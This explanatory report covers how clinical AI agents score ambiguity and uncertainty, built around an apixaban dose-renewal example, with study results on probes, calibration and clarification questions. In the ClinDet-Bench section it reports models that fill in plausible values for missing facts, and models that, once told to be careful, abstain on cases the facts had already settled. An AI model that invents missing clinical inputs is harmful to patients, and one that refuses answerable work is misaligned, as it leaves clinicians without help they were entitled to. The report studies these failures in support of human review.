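# Ambiguity scores and high-risk flags for AI agents' clinical recommendations

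## Ambiguity, uncertainty and risk in an agent's clinical recommendation

A clinical AI agent is a system that works through several steps before it recommends a diagnosis, a test or a drug. It is usually built around a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The agent may read the patient's record, query a laboratory database, look up a guideline or question a clinician. Some agents also attach a number to the recommendation. Depending on the design, the number represents how unclear the case is, how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, or how much harm would result from acting on it if it were wrong. When the number crosses a threshold, the software flags the case, which goes to a clinician for review or back to the patient with a question.

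People use "uncertainty" for several conditions that need quite different handling, and a score that measures one can miss the others completely.

### One prescription, from case to decision

An 83-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. The patient takes the blood thinner apixaban (Eliquis) to prevent a stroke and needs the prescription renewed. The agent handling the request finds the patient's age, weight and diagnosis in the record, but no recent serum creatinine, a blood test of kidney function.

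That gap matters because of the dosing rule in the drug's US label, the Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. Most patients with atrial fibrillation take 5 mg twice a day. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with at least two of three characteristics: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient is 83 and weighs 70 kg, so only the age criterion is met and the dose depends on creatinine. Even an expert can't determine the right dose without that value, because it is 5 mg at a creatinine of 1.4 and 2.5 mg at 1.5.

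Suppose the agent drafts a renewal at 5 mg, the usual dose. In the design described by Matsnev (2026), *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the model outputs two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the chosen action moves the task forward. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request is complete, to 1, when critical details are missing. If request uncertainty reaches the threshold, a fixed rule discards the planned action, in this case the renewal, and sends a question instead.

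Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, but it carries over easily to prescription renewals. Suppose the agent reports an action confidence of 0.9 and a request uncertainty of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5 (all invented numbers). The agent holds the draft renewal and sends the clinic a flag asking for the latest creatinine result and its date. A clinician can then find a result from another hospital, order a blood test, or authorise a few days' supply in the meantime. An agent that used only the confidence score, and flagged anything below 0.8, would have sent the prescription.

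### Four conditions and what each one calls for

The missing creatinine is a case of input ambiguity, in which the description leaves out or is unclear about a fact that the right recommendation depends on. The remedy is to ask for the fact, but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the user may not have it either. Few patients know their own creatinine. Sometimes the fact is available but the lookup failed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat unreliable tools as a separate source of uncertainty, which an agent can address by verifying the result or running the query again. It should probably do that before asking a nurse.

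If the creatinine were instead on file at 1.1 and the patient had had a brain haemorrhage last year, two clinicians with the whole record could reasonably disagree about whether apixaban should continue. This is clinical equipoise, in which more than one option is reasonable even when all the facts are known. Neither more laboratory results nor a better model will settle the question. An agent can help by stating the options and the case for each, so that the clinician and patient can weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke. Kirchhof and colleagues argue for output of this kind, in which an agent sets out the competing possibilities, why it cannot choose between them and what would help. They require the list to reflect the model's actual internal state rather than repeat a stock list from its training data, but this is hard to check.

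In another version, the record is complete and the patient has just started ritonavir, an antiviral. This case has a right answer, because ritonavir raises the level of apixaban in the blood and the FDA label calls for halving a 5 mg dose. A model that lacks this information may still confidently recommend 5 mg. The error would come from a gap in the model's knowledge, so the model should look up the interaction and, if that fails, abstain and hand the case over. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, DeBonis reports from the work of pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora that language models do not do this by default, though interventions can improve the behaviour.

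Severity is the harm that would follow if the recommendation were wrong and somebody acted on it, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A 2 per cent chance of error is tolerable for a skin moisturiser but much less so for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. A person should therefore review some recommendations however confident the model is. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) proposes mandatory human review and documented sign-off for every output that directly influences a diagnosis or treatment, as a minimum standard that has yet to be tested in real clinics. Under such a rule, clinicians would read all of these outputs whatever their ambiguity scores, but could still use the scores to decide which to read first and which lines to check again.

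Holding back a prescription also carries a risk. The apixaban label has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots. According to the label, the drug's effect lasts at least 24 hours after the last dose. If no one reviews a flagged prescription over a long weekend, the patient could therefore be left unprotected. A risk score, which combines the probability of an error with its severity, has to include the harm of waiting as well as the harm of a wrong dose.

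A single confidence score of 0.6 could result from the missing creatinine, the old haemorrhage or the unfamiliar drug interaction, and a reader could not tell which from the number. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that, for agents in general, a method that combines different kinds of uncertainty into one number cannot by itself identify the right response. Matsnev's pair of numbers is an improvement, but it does not represent equipoise or severity.

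### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers have an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether the coin will land heads or tails and whether the word means head or tail. A dictionary can remove the epistemic uncertainty about the word, but nothing comparable exists for the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin.

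The distinction has a mathematical form. Take a collection of models that all fit the training data, and measure how spread out their predictions are by entropy, which is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. Then:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models

The average on the right is the aleatoric part and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two models assign probabilities to whether the patient should take 5 mg or 2.5 mg. If both assign 50% to each dose, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric because the models agree. If one assigns 100% to 5 mg and the other assigns 100% to 2.5 mg, the average of their predictions is still 50% for each dose and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

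A hospital normally runs one model rather than a collection. Lin and colleagues note that the disagreement term is then zero by construction, and any remaining uncertainty counts as aleatoric even where the model lacks a fact. Developers therefore have to use substitutes for the collection.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what information the system can obtain. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with this age and weight have a creatinine of 1.5 or more (an invented figure). A model that sees only age and weight can at best answer "5 mg, with 70 per cent probability", however much data it is trained on, so its uncertainty is irreducible. An agent that can request the blood test can remove that uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect with two groups of data points that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Kirchhof and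 colleagues apply the idea to conversation, where uncertainty can count as reducible while the agent might still ask another question, and as irreducible once it stops asking.

Lin and colleagues classify an underspecified request as aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, yet they recommend a clarifying question to reduce it. This is consistent if "aleatoric" refers to the case as presented, since asking a better question might remove the uncertainty even though a better model would not. Even then, the term covers both the missing creatinine and the equipoise after a haemorrhage, which need different responses.

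There are deeper objections to separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When two models are each certain of a different dose, epistemic uncertainty is maximal if it is defined as disagreement, but close to minimal if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues collect seven such schools of thought. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system that reports both may be giving almost the same information twice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two categories with measures based on a particular decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, provided that people say exactly what they mean by them. The decision-based approach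 looks more useful for designing a flag because it leads directly to the question of what the agent should do next.

### What makes a score good

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an output is correct. It can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well the score separates wrong outputs from right ones by rank, regardless of its actual values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With perfect calibration, answers given 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.

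The table gives invented results for 100 apixaban renewals.

| Stated confidence | Renewals | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.92 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Every correct renewal scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the calibration is very poor. Stated confidence averages about 0.96, while only 80 per cent of the renewals are right, and the twenty with scores of 0.90 or 0.92 are all wrong. A clinic that trusted the stated confidence and flagged anything below 0.90 would flag nothing. A threshold of 0.94 would catch all twenty errors and flag no correct renewals, but the clinic would have to check a batch of past cases to find it.

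Conversely, if the agent gave every one of these renewals a confidence of 0.80, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the errors. Lin and colleagues make this point about constant scores in general.

Once there is a threshold, three more measures describe the flags. Sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations that the system flags. Specificity is the share of correct recommendations that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are on wrong recommendations. Raising the threshold in the table to 0.96 makes the system flag 50 renewals. Sensitivity is still 100 per cent, specificity falls to 62.5 per cent (50 of the 80 correct renewals go unflagged), and positive predictive value is 40 per cent.

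Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are. With 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, a system that checks 1,000 recommendations raises 260 flags if 200 of the recommendations are wrong, and 180 of those flags (69 per cent) are justified. If only 20 are wrong, the system raises 116 flags at the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 18 (about 16 per cent) are justified, so a clinician who checks them finds no error about five times out of six.

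Matsnev, working outside medicine, reports precision and recall (the machine-learning names for positive predictive value and sensitivity) and a combined score, F1. In the household simulation, separating request uncertainty from action confidence raised F1 by 73 per cent over a baseline with a single confidence number, averaged over five language models. F1 here measured how well the agent detected incomplete requests, not wrong answers, and Matsnev had deliberately made half of all requests incomplete. In a clinic where one renewal in fifty lacks a vital fact, a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

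### Unsettled terms and thin evidence

"Ambiguity metric" has no agreed definition. Kirchhof and colleagues at one point use "ambiguity" for whatever an uncertainty score measures. Lin and colleagues treat it as a property of the task. *The AI Socratic Paradox in Personalized Clinical Medicine* (Madhukar, 2025), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses "ambiguity awareness" to mean handling several valid representations of the same thing, including vague clinical categories such as fatigue. A product's "ambiguity score" could measure any of these.

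"High-risk state" has no settled definition either. Regulators and reviewers mostly apply "high risk" to whole systems. The top tier in Ferreira and Rosa's scheme, for example, covers any system that influences diagnostic or treatment decisions, and the label applies at all times. For an agent, it is more useful to define a high-risk state as a point in its work at which the risk score or a fixed rule requires a stop or a review, such as the moment before it sends the apixaban renewal without a creatinine result. Each developer has to decide where those points are.

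Few studies have tested whether medical models' confidence can be trusted. Ferreira and Rosa's scoping review covered 78 studies of language models in healthcare. Only a minority reported calibration, and researchers rarely measured whether a model declines to answer when unsure. An earlier systematic review in JAMA, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4 per cent of them, while 1.2 per cent looked at calibration and uncertainty. About one study (0.2 per cent) tested prescription writing, the task in the apixaban example. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, rated 25 of 35 studies of specially adapted clinical models at high risk of bias, partly because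 the studies had not assessed calibration adequately.

High accuracy cannot replace the missing measurements. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. Newer models have since replaced both. Some of the calibration gap may reflect how each model family expresses confidence, since a self-reported 0.9 is not a standardised internal measurement.

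## Detecting missing or unclear information in the case

An agent can check whether a case is clear enough before it drafts a recommendation. For the apixaban renewal, it should notice that the creatinine is missing. The check uses only the request and the record, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it can't catch a wrong answer to a clear question.

### Ambiguity as a spread of possible answers

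Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, define the ambiguity of a medical question as the entropy of its answers:

U(x) = H(p(y | x))

Here x is the question as written, y is the correct answer, and p(y | x) is the probability of each possible correct answer given only what the question contains. H is entropy, the same measure of spread as in the example of the two disagreeing models. The ambiguity is how much the correct answer varies among all the patients who fit the description. If the correct answer is the same for all of them, the ambiguity is 0, however short the description.

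Suppose again that 30 per cent of patients with this age and weight have a creatinine of 1.5 or more. The right dose is then 5 mg for 70 per cent of them and 2.5 mg for the rest, and the entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

Once the creatinine is on file, the entropy drops to 0. If only 2 per cent of such patients had a high creatinine, the entropy would be 0.14 bits before the test, even though the result could change the dose. A low score can therefore mean that the missing fact is irrelevant or that it rarely matters.

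Nobody knows the true distribution of answers to a free-text clinical question, so a score used in practice has to be an estimate. Liu and colleagues train a classifier to separate clear questions from vague ones and use its output instead of computing the entropy.

### A probe on the model's internal activations

The classifier needs pairs of questions that differ in clarity. Liu and colleagues took exam questions from three existing medical test sets and had a language model make each one vaguer by dropping clinical details, replacing precise terms with loose ones or adding a mild contradiction. One original describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, with a day of burning on urination, and gives her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. The rewrite mentions only a pregnant woman with worsening pain on urination who has tried home remedies. Two people checked 200 of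 the rewrites and judged 96 per cent realistically ambiguous. The collection, CV-MedBench, has 5,029 test questions, each in a clear and a vague version.

The detector, AU-Probe (for "aleatoric uncertainty"), works on the language model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. AU-Probe takes the activation of the last token in the prompt, because at that point the model has processed the whole question but has not started to answer. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

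score = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation, w the weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. Training adjusts the weights until vague questions score near 1 and clear ones near 0. For the main experiments, 240 question pairs were enough, and the language model itself did not change. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and kept the one that separated the two kinds of question best.

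They also tried five thresholds and kept 0.5, which gave the most accurate detection. The system asks for clarification if the score is above 0.5, and otherwise the model answers. In their example, a user asks how to treat an itchy red rash on the arm. The score is 0.82, so the system asks for more detail. The user explains that the rash appeared after they tried a new scented lotion and that they have no swelling or fever. The score falls to 0.39, and the model suggests hydrocortisone cream and perhaps an antihistamine.

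AU-Probe distinguished vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 across four small open models and three test sets. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, scored 0.45 to 0.62, and asking the model to rate the question's clarity scored 0.44 to 0.83. The probe took just over a second per question, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy. With clarification, accuracy on the vague questions rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points, ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points depending on the model and test set.

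### What the probe may be detecting

An AUROC close to 1 is suspiciously high for something as hard to define as ambiguity. A language model wrote all the vague versions, and they differ from the originals in more than missing facts. The question about the pregnant woman, for example, drops from about 95 words to 37 and loses its numbers and medical vocabulary. A classifier could separate the two versions by recognising the style of exam questions, without representing whether the missing facts matter. It might then wrongly classify the apixaban request as clear because the request gives an exact age, weight and diagnosis.

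Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, raise this concern about an earlier experiment with rewritten general-knowledge questions, because its ambiguity signal was strongest in the early layers, which mostly process wording. The evidence from layers is inconclusive for AU-Probe, whose best layer was the 9th in one model and the 32nd in another. But when Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained similar classifiers on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, the AUROC was only about 0.7. Those questions were not medical, so the comparison is loose, but 0.7 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how a probe would perform on questions that nobody had rewritten.

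AU-Probe also had an advantage over semantic entropy in the comparison, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same contrast used in the test. Semantic entropy had no such training and is meant to measure uncertainty about the answer from any cause.

The accuracy gain warrants even more caution. Liu and colleagues ran that test only on the vague versions, and whenever the score exceeded 0.5, they simulated the user's reply by swapping in the original clear question. Nearly every flag was therefore justified. A system that flagged everything would have done about as well or better, so the test does not penalize needless questions. Every simulated reply was also complete, whereas real patients forget, guess and leave messages unanswered.

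Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It needs access to the model's activations, which rules out commercial models that return only text. It also can't detect a false fact in a clearly worded question. If the record contains another patient's creatinine of 1.1, for example, the request looks complete and the score would probably be low.

The score also doesn't identify what information the apixaban agent is missing. In the rash example, the system asked for the user's age, how long the rash had lasted, other symptoms, medical history, current drugs and recent exposures. The apixaban renewal depends on a single blood test, and a clinic that received six questions about it would soon stop reading them.

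### Bounds on what the missing fact could change

When a recommendation follows an explicit rule, ordinary code can identify which missing facts are worth asking about. It tries every possible value of the missing facts and checks whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the agent can proceed without them.

Under the FDA label's dose rule, a patient gets the lower dose if they meet at least two of three criteria (age, weight and creatinine). If the creatinine result is missing, the minimum number of criteria met is the count with a normal result, and the maximum is the count with a high one.

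| Patient, creatinine unknown | Minimum count | Maximum count | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 years, 70 kg | 1 | 2 | 5 mg or 2.5 mg: ask |
| 60 years, 70 kg | 0 | 1 | 5 mg |
| 83 years, 55 kg | 2 | 3 | 2.5 mg |

All three records are missing the same information, but it can change the dose only in the first. A detector that checked only for missing fields would flag all three.

The outcome depends on which dosing rule the code uses. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics* has the same three criteria, but it also calls for the lower dose whenever creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 15 to 29 mL/min, and it does not recommend apixaban below 15. By the usual formula, a 60-year-old man of 70 kg has a clearance below 30 once his creatinine exceeds about 2.6 mg/dL. Under the European rule, then, the missing creatinine result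 could change the recommendation for every patient in the table. Drug interactions widen the bounds further. The FDA label halves the 5 mg dose for patients on ritonavir and advises against the combination for those already on 2.5 mg, so a missing medication list also matters for all three patients. Code that omits this part of the label will wrongly treat the second and third cases as settled.

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested the approach on six clinical calculators, including a pneumonia score and an estimate of kidney function. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown. It must supply an exact quotation for every claim, and a program changes the input to unknown if the quotation isn't in the note. The program then works out the range of possible scores and asks the clinician only for inputs that could move the patient into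 another risk category.

In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, a total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate, and 7 or more is high. If the documented findings add up to 2 points and the only unknown is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 4. That range includes both low and moderate risk, so the system requests the troponin result. If the documented findings add up to 0, the total cannot exceed 2, so the risk is low either way and the system does not request the result.

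The experiment used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and a simulated clinician who answered the questions. With Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes, the bounds method put 99.4 per cent of patients in the right category and asked 0.92 questions per case. Asking for every missing input gave the same accuracy but took 1.78 questions per case. When the system treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2 per cent and 8.5 per cent of patients ended up in a category below their true risk.

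That last error is easy to miss in a headline accuracy figure. In a harder version of the test, the simulated clinician could not answer a tenth of the questions and gave some wrong answers. The bounds method's accuracy dropped to 87.0 per cent, mostly because it gave no decision when the answer it needed was unavailable. Treating missing information as normal was 88.0 per cent accurate, but it still placed 8.4 per cent of patients too low, compared with 0.3 per cent for the bounds method.

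Vera Zúñiga also let a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, run the whole process as an agent. With a reliable clinician, the agent was right 99.6 per cent of the time, though 9.5 per cent of its questions could not have affected the result. With the unreliable one, its accuracy fell to 83.5 per cent and it answered too early in 2.7 per cent of cases, which the bounds method never did. On notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, the agent was right 99.8 per cent of the time, against 98.6 per cent for the bounds method. The argument for the bounds method is therefore more about predictability than accuracy, because someone can inspect the code and see why it did or didn't ask a question.

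These figures are optimistic in absolute terms, because a model from the same family as the main reader wrote the notes. Vera Zúñiga also deliberately made half the cases undecidable from the note alone, which affects the number of questions. But real notes seem to be at least as incomplete. The documented facts settled the risk category in only 52 per cent of 584 published case reports, and in 13 per cent for the HEART score.

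When the missing value can't be obtained, Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the highest risk category still possible. This is sensible in an emergency department, where the usual downside is extra observation or tests. It doesn't work for the apixaban dose, because too much raises the risk of bleeding and too little may not protect the patient enough against stroke, so a clinician has to make that decision.

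### Whether a language model can do this unaided

Most clinical questions can't be answered with a calculator, so it matters whether a model can judge for itself if it has enough information. Researchers have tested this with scoring rules, where the right answer is certain. One such rule, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in atrial fibrillation by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more is high risk. If the 83-year-old in the apixaban example also has heart failure, the total is at least 2, so the patient is high risk regardless of the other items.

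*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on cases of this kind, using only scoring systems that the model had first explained correctly. The models were almost always right when the information was complete, but they often picked a category even when the missing items left it open. When asked for only a verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered that it could not tell in 11 per cent of these open cases, and the best model did so in 64 per cent. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped, but 102 of the 125 remaining errors came from filling in a plausible value for a missing item. The equivalent for the apixaban patient would be to assume a normal creatinine and prescribe 5 mg.

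Telling the models to abstain when unsure improved results on the open cases, but some models then also abstained on cases that the facts had already settled. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on settled cases fell from 81 to 62 per cent. A general instruction to be careful seems to make a model abstain more often in general, without making it much better at identifying which missing information matters.

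Newer models are better at judging whether a case contains enough information when they have time to reason. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which case in each pair contained enough information for a decision. Without reasoning, the models chose wrongly in 34 to 43 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With reasoning, they chose wrongly in 2 to 20 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate.

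In the same experiment, the models apparently treated the amount of relevant information as a sign that they had enough. When the researchers added one relevant fact that left the undecidable case undecidable, errors rose in every model. For Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, they rose from 12.5 to 23.3 per cent, but for GPT-5.5 at full reasoning effort the rise was too small to separate from chance. Irrelevant text of the same length did not raise errors, and without reasoning it had the opposite effect. A long, well-kept record that lacks one decisive fact is therefore a risky input, and the apixaban request could easily come with such a record. The researchers have not yet tested this bias on single cases or in conversations where facts arrive one by one.

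### Choosing questions when there is no fixed rule

A diagnosis from symptoms has no simple cut-off, but a system can still look for the facts that would separate the likely answers. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this with a knowledge graph, a database of links such as those between diseases and their symptoms. The agent lists the diagnoses that fit what the patient has written, then asks a few questions about the undisclosed facts that would tell them apart. The graph determines what to ask, and a language model words the questions and gives the final answer.

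On 1,034 diagnosis queries, five language models named the exact diagnosis first in 58 to 71 per cent of cases with the agent's help, and in at most 11 per cent without any questions. The gap is wide partly because Abbasian and colleagues withheld facts that the models could recover only by asking. The baseline was also very low, since answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29 per cent. For the broad category of illness, the gain was smaller, from between 75 and 84 per cent to about 90. Neither comparison system asked the patient anything, so the experiment shows that the withheld facts were valuable, but not that a knowledge graph picks better questions than a language model would by itself.

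A second test asked whether a food was safe for a patient with an undisclosed health condition. Clarification raised accuracy for all five models, but its effect on dangerous errors varied. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 42 of 186 unsafe foods safe without clarification and 6 with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 5 to 26. Gemini had been cautious when it knew little about the patient, and with more information it raised fewer false alarms but missed more hazards. Clarifying questions can therefore increase dangerous errors, so a clinic would want to count missed hazards and false alarms separately before and after adding them.

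### Comparing interpretations of the request

A request can be unclear even when the case contains all the necessary facts. "Review this patient's apixaban" could mean checking the dose, looking for side effects or finding out whether the patient takes the tablets. *SAGE*, by Chadderwala, Das and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services tool that scores this kind of ambiguity from 0 to 100 before the language model receives the request.

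The tool combines two scores. The first is based on a hand-built list of about 70 concepts, each with the fields in which people use it. "Adverse events", for example, has different meanings in clinical care, drug-safety monitoring, regulation and data standards. A term adds more to the score when its fields are far apart and the rest of the request does little to narrow them down. The second score covers the form of the request, such as whether the verb is specific and whether a time period or study is given. By default, the first score counts for 60 per cent of the total and the second for 40. If the total is above 60 points, the tool instructs the model to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. From 31 to 60, the model gives a partial answer and points out what remains unclear, and at 30 or below it answers in full.

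The evidence for the ambiguity score is slight. Chadderwala and colleagues tested it on 30 queries that one person had labelled as high, medium or low in ambiguity. The score matched the label for 63.3 per cent of the queries, but identified only 4 of the 10 highly ambiguous ones. It rated the other six as medium, so the model would have given partial answers when it should have asked for clarification. The score for form alone identified all ten but did badly on the medium group. One precise request for a named statistic in a named study scored 31, one point too high for a full answer, because some of its terms belong to two fields. The researchers did not test whether the scores lead to better answers.

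Even a better version of this kind of score would miss the problem in the apixaban case, because the gap is in the patient's record, which the score does not examine. The recommendation "Renew apixaban 5 mg twice daily for 90 days" would probably count as clear, since it has a specific verb, drug, dose and period.

### Whether knowing about ambiguity helps predict errors

An ambiguity score might also make other uncertainty scores more useful. A model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge, which suggests an error, or because a question has several acceptable answers, which doesn't necessarily suggest one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores tracked errors well on clear general-knowledge questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They then used an estimate of each question's ambiguity to help predict errors, either by having separate predictors for clear and ambiguous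 questions or by adjusting the predicted chance of error directly.

They measured how well the prediction picks out answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 means that every wrong answer is withheld before any correct one. With Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy as the only uncertainty score, the first design raised the result from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on a trivia set. The gains were much smaller when the predictor already had six uncertainty scores, from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.81 at best on the trivia set. With Llama-3.1-8B and all six scores, there was practically no gain on AmbigQA (0.632 to 0.633), and the second design made the result slightly worse. Results were erratic on a third set, which had only 234 training questions. There, adding the ambiguity estimate to semantic entropy took Qwen3-14B from 0.09 to 0.53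 with one design and to −0.55 with the other.

Even the good results are hard to apply to medicine, because the study counted an answer to an ambiguous question as correct if it matched any of the accepted answers. One question asked how many levels Pac-Man has, and both 256 and 21 were accepted. The predicted chance of error was 74 per cent using semantic entropy alone, and adding the ambiguity estimate lowered it to almost zero. For the apixaban patient, both doses are plausible on the available facts, but only one is right. A predictor trained with the study's scoring could learn to discount the model's uncertainty about the dose, when that uncertainty is a reason to order a blood test.

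## Measuring how unsure a model is of its answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when the case is clear and complete, so the agent also needs a score for the answer itself. The score can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a confidence figure in its output, repeated runs, other models, or a comparison with the evidence in the record. These methods differ in what they cost to run and what access they require. Most measure how probable or stable an answer is for a particular model, so a wrong answer can still get a high confidence score.

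### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The cheapest score reuses these numbers. For an answer of N tokens, s₁ to s_N, written in response to a prompt x:

mean token log-probability = (1/N) Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by N keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

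An average can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose the model writes "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" as five tokens, with a probability of 0.60 for "5" and 0.99 for each of the others (invented figures). The mean log-probability is −0.11, equivalent to a probability of 0.90 per token. A developer would do better to look at the dose token's probability alone, which is only 0.60.

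A model's uncertainty is easy to measure on multiple-choice exam questions, because the whole answer is one letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the letter's token. For all nine models, the token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated rating did. The table shows the results for four of the models.

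| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly. Flagging answers with low token probability, at the best threshold, would have caught 87 per cent of its errors but also flagged 21 per cent of its correct answers. About 28 per cent of all answers would have been flagged, and one in three of those was wrong. Flagging answers with low stated confidence would have caught 74 per cent of the errors and flagged about 38 per cent of all answers, of which one in five was wrong.

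The best threshold for GPT-4o's token probability was 100 per cent after rounding, so even a probability of 95 per cent was a warning sign for this model. Perplexity, a score calculated from every token in the output, did worse than the probability of the answer letter's token alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b), which is consistent with the dilution in the apixaban example.

The text before the answer also affects the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on general questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in which they measured its token probability. The AUROC averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC for stated confidence stayed at 0.702 throughout, so the prompt determined which method looked better. An agent should therefore log the probabilities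 as it writes, because software that recomputes them later from a shortened prompt may get a much less informative score.

A more recent medical test gives less encouraging results than the exam questions. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that classify small images of bowel tissue. Google's MedGemma was most confident and least accurate when it answered "smooth muscle". It gave that answer for more than half of the images from an outside source, with an average token probability of 0.942, and was right in 13 per cent of those cases. For background and fat, its average probabilities were lower, at 0.805 and 0.840, but it was right 88 per cent of the time. A model that tends to answer "5 mg" by default could show the same pattern on apixaban doses.

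Uncertainty is also harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering, a problem Bentegeac and colleagues leave to future work. Such a model has usually settled on a dose before it writes its answer, so the dose token may have a probability near 1 even if other doses were almost as likely earlier in the reasoning.

Token probabilities take almost no effort to record, but the model's supplier has to release them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their token probabilities were not available. A hospital could run the finished text through a separate open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result measures the second model's uncertainty about the text.

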